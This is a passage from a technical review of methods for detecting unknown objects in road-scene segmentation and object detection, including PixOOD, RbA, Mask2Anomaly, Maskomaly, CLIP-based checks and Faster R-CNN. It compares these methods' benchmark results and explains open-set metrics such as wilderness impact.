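The papers on these methods report small losses in mIoU, usually a point or less, but they measure these losses with rejection switched off. *DenseHybrid* also measured open-IoU, which counts rejection errors. That metric requires labels for both known classes and unknown objects, so the paper used synthetic images from StreetHazards. It chose the threshold on one virtual town and applied it to another, then swapped the towns.

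| Method | AP on StreetHazards | mIoU, rejection off | Open-mIoU, rejection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 7.5 | 65.0 | 35.1 |
| Max logit | 11.6 | 65.0 | 41.2 |
| Energy, trained on stand-ins | 12.9 | 63.3 | 42.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 14.6 | 61.7 | 43.8 |
| DenseHybrid | 30.2 | 63.0 | 45.8 |

DenseHybrid loses 2 points with rejection off and gains 4.6 over max logit with it on, which seems a good trade. But it still loses 17 points from closed to open scoring. This loss also depends little on AP. DenseHybrid has twice the AP of outlier exposure, yet its open-mIoU is only 2 points higher. At 95% recall, false alarms on known pixels decide the result, and DenseHybrid still flags 13% of those pixels.

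### PixOOD: comparing patches with pretrained features

The segmentation network learns features to tell the known classes apart, so they may not represent what makes an unknown object different. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2024) instead uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that was trained without road labels and stays fixed. The method uses no unknown objects in training, real or pasted. DINOv2 turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into a vector.

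As de Martino and colleagues describe the scoring, it proceeds in four steps for every patch:

1. A small network trained on Cityscapes computes a logit for each known class.
2. For each class, the method finds the nearest of 1,000 prototypes, which are typical feature vectors distilled from the training patches of that class, and records the distance to it. A class such as road needs many prototypes because asphalt, cobbles and markings all look different.
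3. The logit and the distance form a point in a plane. The method compares how likely that point is for real patches of the class with how likely it is under a reference distribution for unknown ones. The ratio of the two is *r*.
4. A lookup table converts *r* into *F*, the share of training patches of the class whose ratio is no higher. The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest *F* over all classes.

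The ratio comes from the Neyman-Pearson approach to testing, which fixes the share of known patches that a method may wrongly reject and then minimizes the share of unknown patches it misses. The group had already applied this approach to whole images in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023).

The fourth step puts all classes on one scale, as standardising does for max logits, but uses the full distribution instead of a mean and a variance. It also lets the threshold limit the false-alarm rate. If the threshold is 0.95, the method rejects a patch only when *F* is below 0.05 for every class. At most about 5% of the patches of any known class can fall below that value for their own class, so the false-alarm rate should stay under 5% on images like those in training. This limit is not guaranteed on other images, because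 known classes may look different there.

Vojíř and colleagues report that PixOOD achieves the best results on four of seven datasets, which cover a wide range of problems beyond roads. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets, PixOOD comes close to methods trained on stand-ins for unknown objects in the case of RoadObstacle21, but falls far behind them on RoadAnomaly21.

### Running PixOOD in a car

The original program was too slow to use while driving. De Martino and colleagues ran it on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for vehicles and robots, with a small version of DINOv2 and images shrunk to 640 pixels across. It took 235 milliseconds per image, or 4.3 images per second. Most of that time was spent on the scoring steps, which ran on the main processor while the rest ran on the graphics processor.

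The team moved the scoring to the graphics processor. Since the score for each class depends on only two numbers, they computed it in advance on a grid of 200 by 200 points and interpolated between them. A first version, which still looked up the table exactly, changed AP by less than 0.15% and cut the processing time to 62 milliseconds per image. Compiling the whole program for the hardware, with the grid in place, cut it to 13 milliseconds, or 75 images per second, against a target of 25. A desktop RTX 4060 card processes 182 images per second. At 45 mph, a car travels 4.7 m in the original processing time and 0.3 m in the new one.

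The team measured these times on reduced images, excluding loading and preparation, but measured accuracy on road scenes at the full width of 2048 pixels. At 640 pixels, each patch covers about 45 by 45 pixels of the original photograph, so a small distant obstacle may occupy a fraction of one patch. The team tested smaller sizes on OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway images with obstacles added by computer. The DINOv2 version had an AP of 43.6 at 1,792 pixels, 46.8 at 896 and 39.5 at 640. A version built on the newer DINOv3, which uses larger patches, fell from 56.8 to 10.6. Running at 75 images per second therefore loses some accuracy, and nobody has yet measured how much on roads.

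### False alarms outside the road

The figures behind the earlier objection to road-only scoring come from the same study, in which de Martino and colleagues scored PixOOD on Lost and Found, first on the road region alone and then on every pixel of the frame.

| PixOOD version | Road only: AP | FPR95 | Whole frame: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 70.5 |
| DINOv3 | 78.9 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 62.1 |

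Obstacles fill roughly 0.1% of a Lost and Found frame, so random scores would have a whole-frame AP of about 0.1%. An AP of 0.2% is hardly better. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, the DINOv2 version also flags about 1.5 million of the 2.1 million pixels in each frame.

But the whole-frame figures probably overstate the problem. Whole-frame scoring treats everything outside the road as known, although real streets contain bins, benches and other objects that belong to none of the 19 classes. Chan and colleagues show a frame from the same dataset in which their method correctly flags a rubbish bin at the roadside. Whole-frame scoring would count that as a false alarm.

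However, unlabelled street furniture can hardly fill most of a frame, so many of the alarms must be on buildings, vegetation and sky. A pixel method can do much better than this when the whole frame is scored. Fishyscapes includes known classes away from the road and leaves out doubtful regions. Its obstacles come from the same recordings, and DenseHybrid has an AP of 43.9 and an FPR95 of 6.2% on them. The comparison is loose because the labels and frames differ. Running PixOOD with the Fishyscapes labels would be a fairer test, and would separate its errors on known classes from its alarms on unlabelled objects.

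## Rejected by All and Mask2Anomaly: scoring regions instead of pixels

The pixel methods judge each small patch alone, so they struggle with ambiguous patches, especially on the edge between two known objects. Around 2022 several groups moved to networks that propose whole regions and classify each region once. Nayal and colleagues did so with RbA ("rejected by all"), as did Rai, Cermelli and colleagues with Mask2Anomaly in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023). Scores rose sharply, but the move to regions explains only part of the rise. The best new networks also had stronger feature extractors, and most still trained on pasted objects.

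### From object queries to class scores

Both methods build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022 with three parts. The backbone extracts features from the image. The pixel decoder turns them into a feature vector for each pixel. The transformer decoder starts with the same 100 learned vectors for every image, called object queries, and updates each one with information from the image and the other queries.

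Each finished query *n* produces two outputs. The first is a region mask, which gives every pixel *x* a membership value *M*ₙ(*x*) between 0 and 1. The second is a single set of class probabilities *P*ₙ for the whole region, covering the 19 known classes and an extra class, "no object". The score of known class *k* at a pixel is a sum over all queries:

*L*ₖ(*x*) = Σₙ *P*ₙ(*k*) · *M*ₙ(*x*)

For example, if one query gives a region a 0.97 probability of being a car, and a pixel has a membership of 0.98 in that region, the query adds about 0.95 to the pixel's car score.

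In training, the network matches each labelled region to the query whose output fits it best, and that query learns to reproduce the region and its class. The unmatched queries learn to output "no object", which the sum leaves out. The scores at a pixel therefore don't have to add up to 1, unlike softmax probabilities. If no known-class region covers a crate, all 19 of its scores can be close to 0. Mask2Former's ordinary output still labels the crate with the highest-scoring class, but an anomaly score can use the low scores.

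### Do single queries recognise their class alone?

Nayal and colleagues expected the matching to make queries specialise. They took a network trained on Cityscapes, ran it on BDD100K, a US driving dataset, and counted how often each query predicted each class with high confidence. One query dominated the high-confidence predictions for each known class.

They then tested whether these specialists depend on the other queries. For each class, they kept only its specialist and measured the IoU on Cityscapes. They removed the other queries either before the transformer decoder, so the specialist could use only the image, or after it, so the queries could still exchange information. Most classes scored about the same as in the full network either way. IoU dropped for rare classes such as train, truck and bus, though slightly less when the queries could interact.

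The team concludes that the network behaves roughly like independent yes-or-no classifiers, one per class. The experiment supports this for known objects, but it doesn't test whether every classifier gives an unknown object a low score. The exceptions are also a concern because they include truck and bus, which are among the classes an unfamiliar vehicle most resembles.

### The RbA score

If each class has its own yes-or-no classifier and a pixel can belong to only one class, the probability that it belongs to none is 1 minus the sum of the class probabilities. Nayal and colleagues turn each class score into a value between 0 and 1 with the function tanh and drop the constant 1, which shifts every pixel equally:

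RbA(*x*) = −Σₖ tanh(*L*ₖ(*x*))

The table compares this with the negative max logit for three invented pixels in a network with three classes: car, road and person. Higher values indicate more anomalous pixels.

| Pixel | Class scores | Negative max logit | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a car | (0.95, 0, 0) | −0.95 | −0.74 |
| Car-road boundary | (0.45, 0.45, 0) | −0.45 | −0.84 |
| Unknown object | (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | −0.05 | −0.15 |

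Max logit puts the boundary pixel midway between the car and the unknown object, while RbA puts it slightly below the car because two moderate scores add up to about as much as one high score. This affects how the methods rank unknown objects that partly resemble a known class. An object with a score of 0.5 for car and 0 for the rest has a max-logit score of −0.50, so it ranks as less anomalous than the boundary. Its RbA score is −0.46, well above the boundary's −0.84, so RbA ranks it as more anomalous.

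The same sum can also make an unknown object look known. Suppose a dog receives 0.3 each for person, vegetation and terrain, the kind of patchwork that SynBoost was built to catch. Its RbA score is −0.87, which ranks it as less anomalous than the car, whereas its max logit score of −0.30 ranks it as more anomalous than the boundary. RbA assumes that several weak scores mean an unclear patch of known background and that unknown objects receive almost no score from any class. Nayal and colleagues support this by clustering real pixels by their class scores. The clusters had one high score, two moderate scores, several weak scores or almost none. The last cluster consisted of unknown pixels, but unknown pixels could also fall into the others.

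### Training RbA on pasted objects

RbA works without any unknown objects in training. An optional second stage fine-tunes the network on Cityscapes images with pasted COCO objects, using a penalty on the pasted pixels:

Σ max(0, α − RbA(*x*))², with α = 5

RbA can't rise above 0, so the network never reaches the target of 5, and the loss keeps pushing every known-class score on the pasted pixels towards 0. A pasted crate that the network labels as road with a score of 0.95 contributes 32.9 to the loss, and one with a score of 0 for every class contributes 25, the minimum.

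This stage updates only 0.21% of the network's parameters, in the layers that turn each finished query into a mask and a class. It pastes an object from a set of 300 COCO images into about one in ten Cityscapes images. Fine-tuning the whole network instead lowered AP on RoadAnomaly from 85.4 to 76.0 and mIoU from 82.2 to 80.8, though it raised AP on the Fishyscapes obstacles from 70.8 to 73.9.

The team also ran earlier scoring methods on the same Mask2Former network, with a Swin-B backbone. The Fishyscapes columns show results on the validation images with real obstacles.

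| Method on the same network | Pasted objects in training | RoadAnomaly AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes AP | FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | no | 77.3 | 16.9 | 58.5 | 22.1 | 82.3 |
| RbA | no | 78.5 | 11.8 | 61.0 | 10.6 | 82.3 |
| PEBAL | yes | 79.0 | 7.2 | 62.7 | 25.6 | 75.3 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 78.6 | 12.3 | 36.9 | 21.1 | 80.3 |
| RbA | yes | 85.4 | 6.9 | 70.8 | 6.3 | 82.2 |

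The first two rows differ only in the score. Changing from max logit to RbA adds only one to three points of AP, but it halves the false alarms on Fishyscapes and cuts them by almost a third on RoadAnomaly. This fits the worked example, since boundary pixels are numerous and max logit ranks them too high. Adding pasted objects raises AP by another 7 to 10 points and barely lowers mIoU.

On SegmentMeIfYouCan, RbA trained without pasted objects had an AP of 86.1 on RoadAnomaly21 and 87.8 on RoadObstacle21, slightly better than maximised entropy, which trains on outliers. Training with pasted objects raised AP to 90.9 and 91.8. It also raised mean F1, which is computed over objects instead of pixels, from 42.0 to 46.8 on RoadAnomaly21 and from 50.4 to 60.9 on RoadObstacle21.

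### Mask2Anomaly: attention, contrast and refinement

Rai and colleagues started with the simplest region score, 1 − max *L*ₖ(*x*), on a Mask2Former with ResNet-50, an older and smaller backbone. Its AP on the Fishyscapes validation obstacles was only 10.6, lower than the 14.6 that Tian and colleagues measured for a pixel network with max logit. Rai and colleagues then made three changes, and their paper gives enough intermediate results to separate their effects.

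| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former with ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| Global masked attention added | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| Contrastive training on pasted objects added | 69.0 | 24.1 |
| Mask refinement added | 69.4 | 9.5 |

The first change is global masked attention. In each decoder layer of Mask2Former, a query attends only to pixels inside the region it predicted in the previous layer. This speeds up training and helps with known classes, but an unknown object outside the predicted regions receives little attention. Global masked attention adds a second attention term for the pixels outside the region and sums the two. It also improved segmentation of known classes, raising mIoU on Cityscapes from 77.4 to 80.5.

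The second change, mask contrastive learning, is outlier exposure with a margin. If *f* is the anomaly score 1 − max *L*ₖ, the loss is

- ½ *f*² for a known pixel
- ½ max(0, 0.75 − *f*)² for a pasted pixel

The formula in the paper uses −max *L*ₖ instead of *f*, but that would penalise the network for recognising known pixels confidently, so the team presumably meant *f*. The car pixel from the worked example has an *f* of 0.05 and adds about 0.001 to the loss, while the boundary pixel has an *f* of 0.55 and adds 0.15. A pasted crate pixel that the network takes for road, with an *f* of 0.05, adds 0.25. The loss therefore both corrects confident mistakes and lowers the scores on boundaries. It accounts for 37 of the 59 points of AP in the table.

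Mask refinement relies on the distinction between classes of countable "things", such as cars and people, and shapeless "stuff", such as sky and vegetation. Rai and colleagues assume that unknown objects are things and usually stand on the road, so they set the anomaly score to zero in every region that the network labels as stuff other than road. This removed more than half of the remaining false alarms but hardly changed AP.

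The rule gives an anomaly score of zero to any unknown object that the network has labelled as stuff. This would include the load of hay in Lis and colleagues' failure case, which their segmentation network labelled as vegetation. A car that brakes for any vegetation in its lane would still be safe, but the anomaly output would not help.

Rai and colleagues' main claim is that Mask2Anomaly cuts the average FPR95 over five test sets by 60% compared with the previous best method, DenseHybrid (from 16.8% to 6.7%). Practically all of this reduction comes from the 60 images of RoadAnomaly, where they report 64.0% for DenseHybrid and 13.5% for Mask2Anomaly. The gains and losses cancel out over the other four sets. DenseHybrid has fewer false alarms on RoadAnomaly21 (9.8% against 14.6%), and the two methods are about level in both AP and FPR95 on the hidden Fishyscapes test obstacles.

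The case for Mask2Anomaly is stronger when results are scored by object rather than by pixel. Its mean F1 is 69.8 on RoadObstacle21 and 48.6 on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 50.7 and 31.1 for DenseHybrid. Predicting regions does not explain this result by itself, since the unmodified Mask2Former, which also predicts regions, scored 4.8 and 15.3.

Mask2Anomaly also depends less than DenseHybrid on which objects are pasted into the training images. Rai and colleagues trained both models twice, each time with a different random set of 300 COCO images. On the RoadObstacle21 validation images, DenseHybrid's AP was 66.9 with one set and 79.6 with the other, while Mask2Anomaly's was 92.9 and 92.3. Mask2Anomaly is known to miss very small objects and to flag potholes. These benchmarks count potholes as false alarms, although the warning might be useful to a driver.

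### Maskomaly: reading anomalies from an unchanged network

Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023), in *Maskomaly*, left Mask2Former's weights unchanged and looked for queries that already respond to unknown objects. Their method combines two scores. The rejection score is low wherever a known-class region covers the pixel confidently:

reject(*x*) = min over known regions of (1 − *M*ₙ(*x*) · max *P*ₙ)

The acceptance score is high where one of a few selected queries covers the pixel and assigns it to the extra class instead of a known one. The final score is 0.6 times the rejection score plus 0.4 times the acceptance score. The method sets the rejection score close to zero where two known regions overlap along a border.

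The acceptance score matters when a known region covers an unknown object. Suppose the road region covers a crate with a product of 0.95, but a selected query also covers it with 0.9. The crate's combined score is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39, while ordinary road with the same product and no selected query scores 0.03.

Ackermann and Sakaridis describe the method as zero-shot because it trains on no anomalies. But they selected the queries by their overlap with labelled anomalies in the ten validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan. They used the same images to find the queries that cover ambiguous ground, which the rejection score then treats as known. On RoadAnomaly, rejection with the border rule had an AP of 45.5. Adding the selected queries raised it to 63.2, and adding the ground queries raised it to 70.9. On the hidden RoadAnomaly21 test set, rejection with the border rule had an AP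 of 58.4, and the complete method had 93.4.

The table gives the RoadAnomaly21 results that Ackermann and Sakaridis list for four methods built on Mask2Former. EAM, a 2023 method by Matej Grcić, Josip Šarić and Siniša Šegvić, also scores whole masks by how uncertain the network is about them.

| Method | Unknown objects used in development | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | none | 76.3 | 93.9 |
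| RbA | none | 86.1 | 15.9 |
| Maskomaly | ten labelled images, for choosing queries | 93.4 | 6.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | pasted objects | 88.7 | 14.6 |
| EAM | pasted or other stand-ins | 93.8 | 4.1 |
| RbA | pasted objects | 94.5 | 4.6 |

RbA's 94.5 is higher than the 90.9 in the early version of its paper, probably because the team later submitted an improved model. EAM's two rows show the largest effect of outlier exposure in these comparisons. Without stand-ins, EAM ranks most unknown pixels correctly, but its FPR95 of 93.9% means that at least about 5% of them get anomaly scores as low as those of ordinary road.

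Maskomaly's scores are also easier to threshold. Ackermann and Sakaridis measured the widest range of thresholds, as a share of the scale from 0 to 1, that keeps pixel F1 above 60%. On RoadAnomaly, this range was 67% for Maskomaly and 25% for maximised entropy, although maximised entropy had the higher AP (79.7 against 70.9). A wide range is useful in driving because developers have few labelled unknown objects for setting a threshold. The method adds 182 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor. A version for the graphics card that skips the border rule takes about half a millisecond.

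### How much comes from the backbone

Most earlier pixel methods used a WideResNet-38 backbone, while the main RbA and Maskomaly results use the newer Swin. Nayal and colleagues trained RbA with five backbones and tested it on RoadAnomaly.

| Backbone | AP without pasted objects | FPR95 | AP with pasted objects | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 | 21.6 | 90.0 | 52.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 38.1 | 82.7 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
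| MViT | 57.2 | 85.8 | 73.1 | 24.9 |
| MixT | 65.7 | 24.6 | 78.1 | 12.4 |
| Swin-B | 78.5 | 11.8 | 85.4 | 6.9 |

Without pasted objects, the choice of backbone changes AP by 57 points, far more than the choice of score does. The same paper lists an AP of 22.4 for pixel entropy with ResNet-101. Scoring regions with RbA adds about 16 points, and changing the backbone to Swin-B adds another 40. Pasted objects add 24 points to the ResNet-101 version but only 7 to the Swin-B version, so a strong backbone provides part of the gain that would otherwise come from outlier exposure.

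With a WideResNet-38 backbone and pasted objects, RbA has an AP of 52.0 on RoadAnomaly. The published figures for pixel methods with that backbone are too inconsistent to tell whether this is better. PEBAL has 45, but maximised entropy has 49 according to Rai and colleagues and 80 according to Ackermann and Sakaridis. RbA's advantage over pixel methods on this dataset may therefore depend mostly on the Swin backbone.

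The results on small obstacles follow the same pattern. Rai and colleagues' plain region score had an AP of 10.6 on the Fishyscapes validation obstacles with ResNet-50 and 31.0 with Swin-S. Nayal and colleagues' max logit, which ranks pixels in the same order as that score, had an AP of 58.5 on these images with Swin-B. Part of the gap between 31.0 and 58.5 comes from Nayal and colleagues using one transformer decoder layer instead of Mask2Former's usual nine. They found that extra layers make the masks more accurate but their classification worse, which raises mIoU on known classes and lowers AP on unknown objects.

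Moving pixel methods to Mask2Former didn't always help them either. PEBAL's AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 44 to 79, but its FPR95 on Fishyscapes worsened from 6.6% to 25.6%. DenseHybrid's AP on the same obstacles was 63.8 in its own paper and only 36.9 on Mask2Former. The comparison is a little unfair to both methods, because Nayal and colleagues fine-tuned them with the settings chosen for RbA. The results still suggest that scoring regions helps mainly with large objects and that small ones need a different approach.

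### Unknown objects inside a known region

Scoring by region misses the whole unknown object when a confident known region covers it. If the road region includes a crate and its score there is 0.95, RbA gives every pixel of the crate −0.74, the same as the inside of a car. A pixel method might still flag the crate's edges or some of its planks.

Small unknown obstacles are often absorbed into known-class regions. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that over half of the unknown pixels in the Fishyscapes Lost and Found images belong to such regions. Their rejection score can't find those pixels, and the selected queries don't make up for it. In a reproduction by Yan and Elger, Maskomaly had an AP of 17.2 on the Fishyscapes validation obstacles, although it had 93.4 on RoadAnomaly21.

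RbA's failure cases, from the version trained on pasted objects, show which larger objects a known region can cover:

- It only partly detects tractors and boats because they resemble cars and trucks. PEBAL finds them, at the cost of more false alarms.
- It takes some distant animals for pedestrians, which are one of the most frequent classes in Cityscapes.
- It confidently labels a toy car on the road as a car.

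In all three cases the planner still receives an obstacle. The toy car is the strangest case because its label is arguably correct. The danger is confusing a nearby toy with a distant real car, since both can look small in the image. Nayal and colleagues suggest that telling them apart would require depth or scale, and a LiDAR sensor measures both.

Outlier exposure can stop a model from confidently labeling many unknown objects as known classes, as EAM's drop in FPR95 from 93.9% to 4.1% shows. It is less likely to work on objects that look like a known class, because lowering the car score on a toy car may also lower it on real cars.

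### Checking regions with CLIP

Since 2025, several groups have added a second check using CLIP, a model that links images with text. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, which cover far more kinds of object than Cityscapes does.

*Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) uses only CLIP's text encoder. It converts descriptions of the 19 known classes into vectors, compares these with Mask2Anomaly's image features to get a second set of class scores, and averages them with Mask2Anomaly's own. This is meant to prevent high anomaly scores on trees and sky. AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 79.5 to 82.7. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images, the results were identical to max logit's.

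Their Fishyscapes results are hard to trust. They list Mask2Anomaly at an AP of 1.0 on the Lost and Found validation images, where Rai and colleagues reported 69.4, although both used the released weights or the original model. They probably made an error in the reproduction. They also set the weight of the final average separately for that dataset and had no other images to test it on.

*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) uses image-and-text vectors to name an unknown object as well as mark it. It can then add the name to its list of known classes immediately, whereas an earlier method, ContMAV, needs several examples first. A correct name would help the planner more than the label "unknown" because the planner could predict that a dog moves and a mattress doesn't, but a wrong one would bring back the error that rejection is meant to prevent.

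Yan and Elger address the small obstacles that Maskomaly misses. Their method needs no retraining and starts from the observation that one Mask2Former query consistently covers the road:

1. It takes the road region from that query and fills in its outline to make a solid polygon.
2. Any gap, meaning an area inside the polygon that the road query left out, becomes a candidate. Cars and pedestrians leave gaps as well.
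3. It cuts out each candidate and lets CLIP compare it with 19 short descriptions, one per known class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If one description receives a probability above 0.8, the candidate counts as known and receives an anomaly score of 0.05. Otherwise it receives 0.99.
5. The accepted candidates overwrite Maskomaly's score map, which stays the same elsewhere.

On the Fishyscapes validation obstacles, this raised AP from 17.2 to 67.4 and lowered FPR95 from 35.7% to 11.2%. When trained without pasted objects, RbA has an AP of 61.0 and an FPR95 of 10.6%. On RoadAnomaly, where the objects are larger, AP rose only from 73.2 to 75.3.

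CLIP's probabilities over the 19 descriptions add up to 1, so the check has the same closed-set flaw as the segmentation network, and a crate could still receive a probability over 0.8 for one class. Yan and Elger therefore tried adding broad descriptions, such as "an unexpected object on the road", to give CLIP an alternative to the 19. AP on Fishyscapes rose to 75.0, the highest in their comparison, while FPR95 stayed the same.

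The method finds an object only if the road query leaves a gap where the object is. If the road region covers a crate completely, the crate never reaches CLIP, even though this is when CLIP's check is most needed. The method may also miss an obstacle at the edge of the road, because it would dent the outline of the road region instead of leaving a hole inside it. The road query is number 20 in this network but could be any of the hundred after retraining, so developers would have to identify it again for each new version of the software.

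## Faster R-CNN: how a detector learns to treat unknown objects as background

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so even a crate mislabeled as road receives an anomaly score. An object detector draws boxes only around the objects it finds. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that most rejection methods for detectors score only these boxes, so they miss any object without a box.

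Training causes some of these misses. Detectors learn from photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects of a few classes, and training treats everything unlabelled as background. *Faster R-CNN*, by Ren, He and colleagues, describes a two-stage detector trained this way.

### One training step with three cars and a dog

Suppose a street photograph of about 1000 by 600 pixels contains three labelled cars and a dog that nobody labelled. The first stage, the region proposal network, places anchors on a coarse grid. Anchors are boxes of preset sizes and shapes, and about 6,000 of them lie fully inside the image. The network gives each an objectness score, its estimate of the probability that the anchor contains an object. The training procedure then sorts the anchors by their IoU with the labelled boxes:

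- An anchor with an IoU above 0.7 with a labelled box is positive.
- An anchor with an IoU below 0.3 with every labelled box is negative.
- The procedure ignores nearly all the others.

An anchor that fits the dog perfectly has an IoU of 0 with all three cars, so it is labeled negative, just like an anchor on empty sky.

Each step uses 256 anchors, at most half of them positive. Suppose 12 anchors are positive and 88 are ignored. The step then draws 244 negatives at random from the remaining 5,900, so each has about a 4% chance of being drawn. If ten of these anchors fit the dog closely, the chance that the step uses at least one of them is 34%. Over ten passes through the training images, it is more than 98%.

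A dog anchor also influences training far more than a sky anchor. The loss for a negative with objectness *s* is −ln(1 − *s*), so if the network gives the dog 0.8 and the sky 0.01, the losses are 1.6 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the dog's score down harder when the dog looks more like an object to the network.

The second stage receives about 2,000 proposals, which are the first stage's boxes after adjustment and removal of near-duplicates. It assigns each one a known class or "background". Sampling follows the rules of an earlier detector, Girshick's *Fast R-CNN* (2015), and draws 64 proposals from each image. A quarter of them have an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled object and take its class. The rest have a highest IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 and are labelled "background".

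If the dog is alone on the road, a proposal around it has an IoU of 0 with every car. This is below the lower limit of 0.1, so the procedure never samples the proposal and the second stage learns nothing from it. If the dog stands in front of a car, the procedure can sample the proposal and label it background. For example, a dog box of 100 by 80 pixels inside a car box of 200 by 150 has an IoU of 8,000/30,000, or 0.27.

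Girshick describes the limit as a way to focus on hard examples, not to protect unlabelled objects. Ren and colleagues dropped it when they trained on COCO, taking background examples from all proposals with an IoU below 0.5. This raised accuracy on the known classes, but it also allowed proposals on the lone dog to be used as background examples. *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (2020) gives the later default as 512 proposals, three-quarters of them background. If all 512 come from this image, each proposal on the dog has about a one-in-five chance of selection. With five such proposals, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one is selected and the detector is trained to treat the dog as background.

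*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) argues that the 0.1 limit skips difficult background regions that are rare but important, and proposes training on the examples with the highest loss instead of a random sample. If the second stage confidently mistakes the dog for a horse, that proposal has one of the highest losses, so the method selects it among the first.

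This training is correct for a detector that only has to find cars, since a dog is not a car. But when the detector is in use, the objectness score also determines which regions reach the second stage, because Faster R-CNN keeps only a few hundred of the highest-scoring proposals. If the dog's score is too low, no later step can recover it.

### One-stage and query-based detectors

One-stage detectors skip the proposals and classify anchors directly. SSD, an early example, has a background class like that of Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet has no background class and instead makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each known class. Training pushes all these predictions towards "no" for an anchor that matches no labelled object.

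RetinaNet also uses all the anchors instead of a sample. To prevent the many easy negatives from dominating, its focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the network gives the right answer. If it gives the dog a car score of 0.8, *p* is 0.2 and the loss is about 1.0. A patch of sky with a car score of 0.01 has a loss of about one millionth. The dog therefore counts about a million times as much as the sky, compared with 160 times in the proposal network.

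The YOLO detectors compute an objectness score and class scores together. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) notes that YOLO's developers present objectness as the probability that a box contains a known object, but that the score is also high for many unknown objects. Training on unlabelled objects as negatives therefore leaves some general signs of an object in the detector's output, and some remedies use them.

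DETR and its successors use object queries, and as in Mask2Former, every query not matched to a labelled object learns to output "no object". With 100 queries and three labelled cars, 97 queries learn this output, including any that detects the unlabelled dog. No overlap threshold or random sampling can exclude that query from the loss, although the original DETR gives the class loss of unmatched queries only a tenth of the normal weight. A second query on a car also learns "no object", so the label covers both background and duplicates.

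Query-based detectors also miss many unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues trained DINO-DETR, a successor of DETR, on the known classes of nuImages, a driving dataset. They counted each of its boxes as a detection of an unknown object, whatever class the model predicted. AP was 12.0 on RoadObstacle21, 5.2 on Lost and Found and 2.4 on RoadAnomaly21. This AP is computed over boxes instead of pixels and averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

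### Elephants labelled as cows

Detectors do not treat every unknown object as background. Dhamija and colleagues compared detectors with three kinds of classifier. Faster R-CNN has a background class, RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and YOLOv2 uses an objectness score. They trained the detectors on the 20 Pascal VOC classes, so an elephant, for example, would be an unknown object. They then mixed images of unknown objects with the ordinary test images and measured how much precision fell.

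Given a photograph of elephants, Faster R-CNN detected a "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and a "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet detected a "cow" with 0.77. The researchers concluded that detecting only known objects in open conditions is far from solved, even though a background class is supposed to reject all other objects. Ordinary tests do not show this clearly because they count a false box on an unknown object the same as one on a random texture.

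One reason detectors label unknown objects as known classes is how they use the background probability. Dhamija and colleagues found that it often exceeds the probability of the correct class even for known objects. Detectors therefore output any known class that scores above a threshold, even if background is more probable. If a crate receives 0.6 for background and 0.3 for car, the detector outputs "car" at a threshold of 0.2 and nothing at 0.5. Raising the threshold turns some wrong labels into missed objects.

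A car needs a detector that separates unknown objects from both background and known classes. Gardiner (2019), in *The Elephant in the Image [new study]*, quotes Dhamija's team as saying that no architecture at the time did this and that they left designing one to future work.

### Wilderness impact and absolute open-set error

The standard measures of open-set detection count only one of these errors, an unknown object that receives a known label. Wilderness impact, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, compares the precision on known classes without unknown objects, *P*_K, with the precision when they are present, *P*_K∪U:

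WI = *P*_K / *P*_K∪U − 1

Let TP be the correct known-class boxes, FP the false ones on ordinary images, and FP_U the extra false boxes on unknown objects. Then *P*_K = TP / (TP + FP) and *P*_K∪U = TP / (TP + FP + FP_U), so

WI = FP_U / (TP + FP)

Absolute open-set error, which later papers trace to *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, is a plain count:

AOSE = number of unknown objects that the detector labels as a known class

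Lower values are better for both. Neither formula includes unknown objects that the detector drops as background. The table shows three invented detectors, each with 800 correct and 200 false boxes on ordinary images. The test adds 400 unknown objects.

| Detector | Given a known class | Labelled "unknown" | Dropped as background | WI | AOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 120 | 0 | 280 | 0.12 | 120 |
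| Suppresses unknown objects | 10 | 0 | 390 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Labels unknown objects | 40 | 240 | 120 | 0.04 | 40 |

The second detector is the best on both measures, although it outputs nothing for 390 of the 400 unknown objects. The third finds 60% of the unknown objects and scores four times worse, but it would be the better choice for a driver-assistance system. Hosoya and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that the two measures show how accurately a detector finds known objects but not how well it finds unknown ones.

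Wilderness impact also depends on the mixture of images. If the test had twice as many unknown objects, all three values would double, so results from different mixtures are not comparable.

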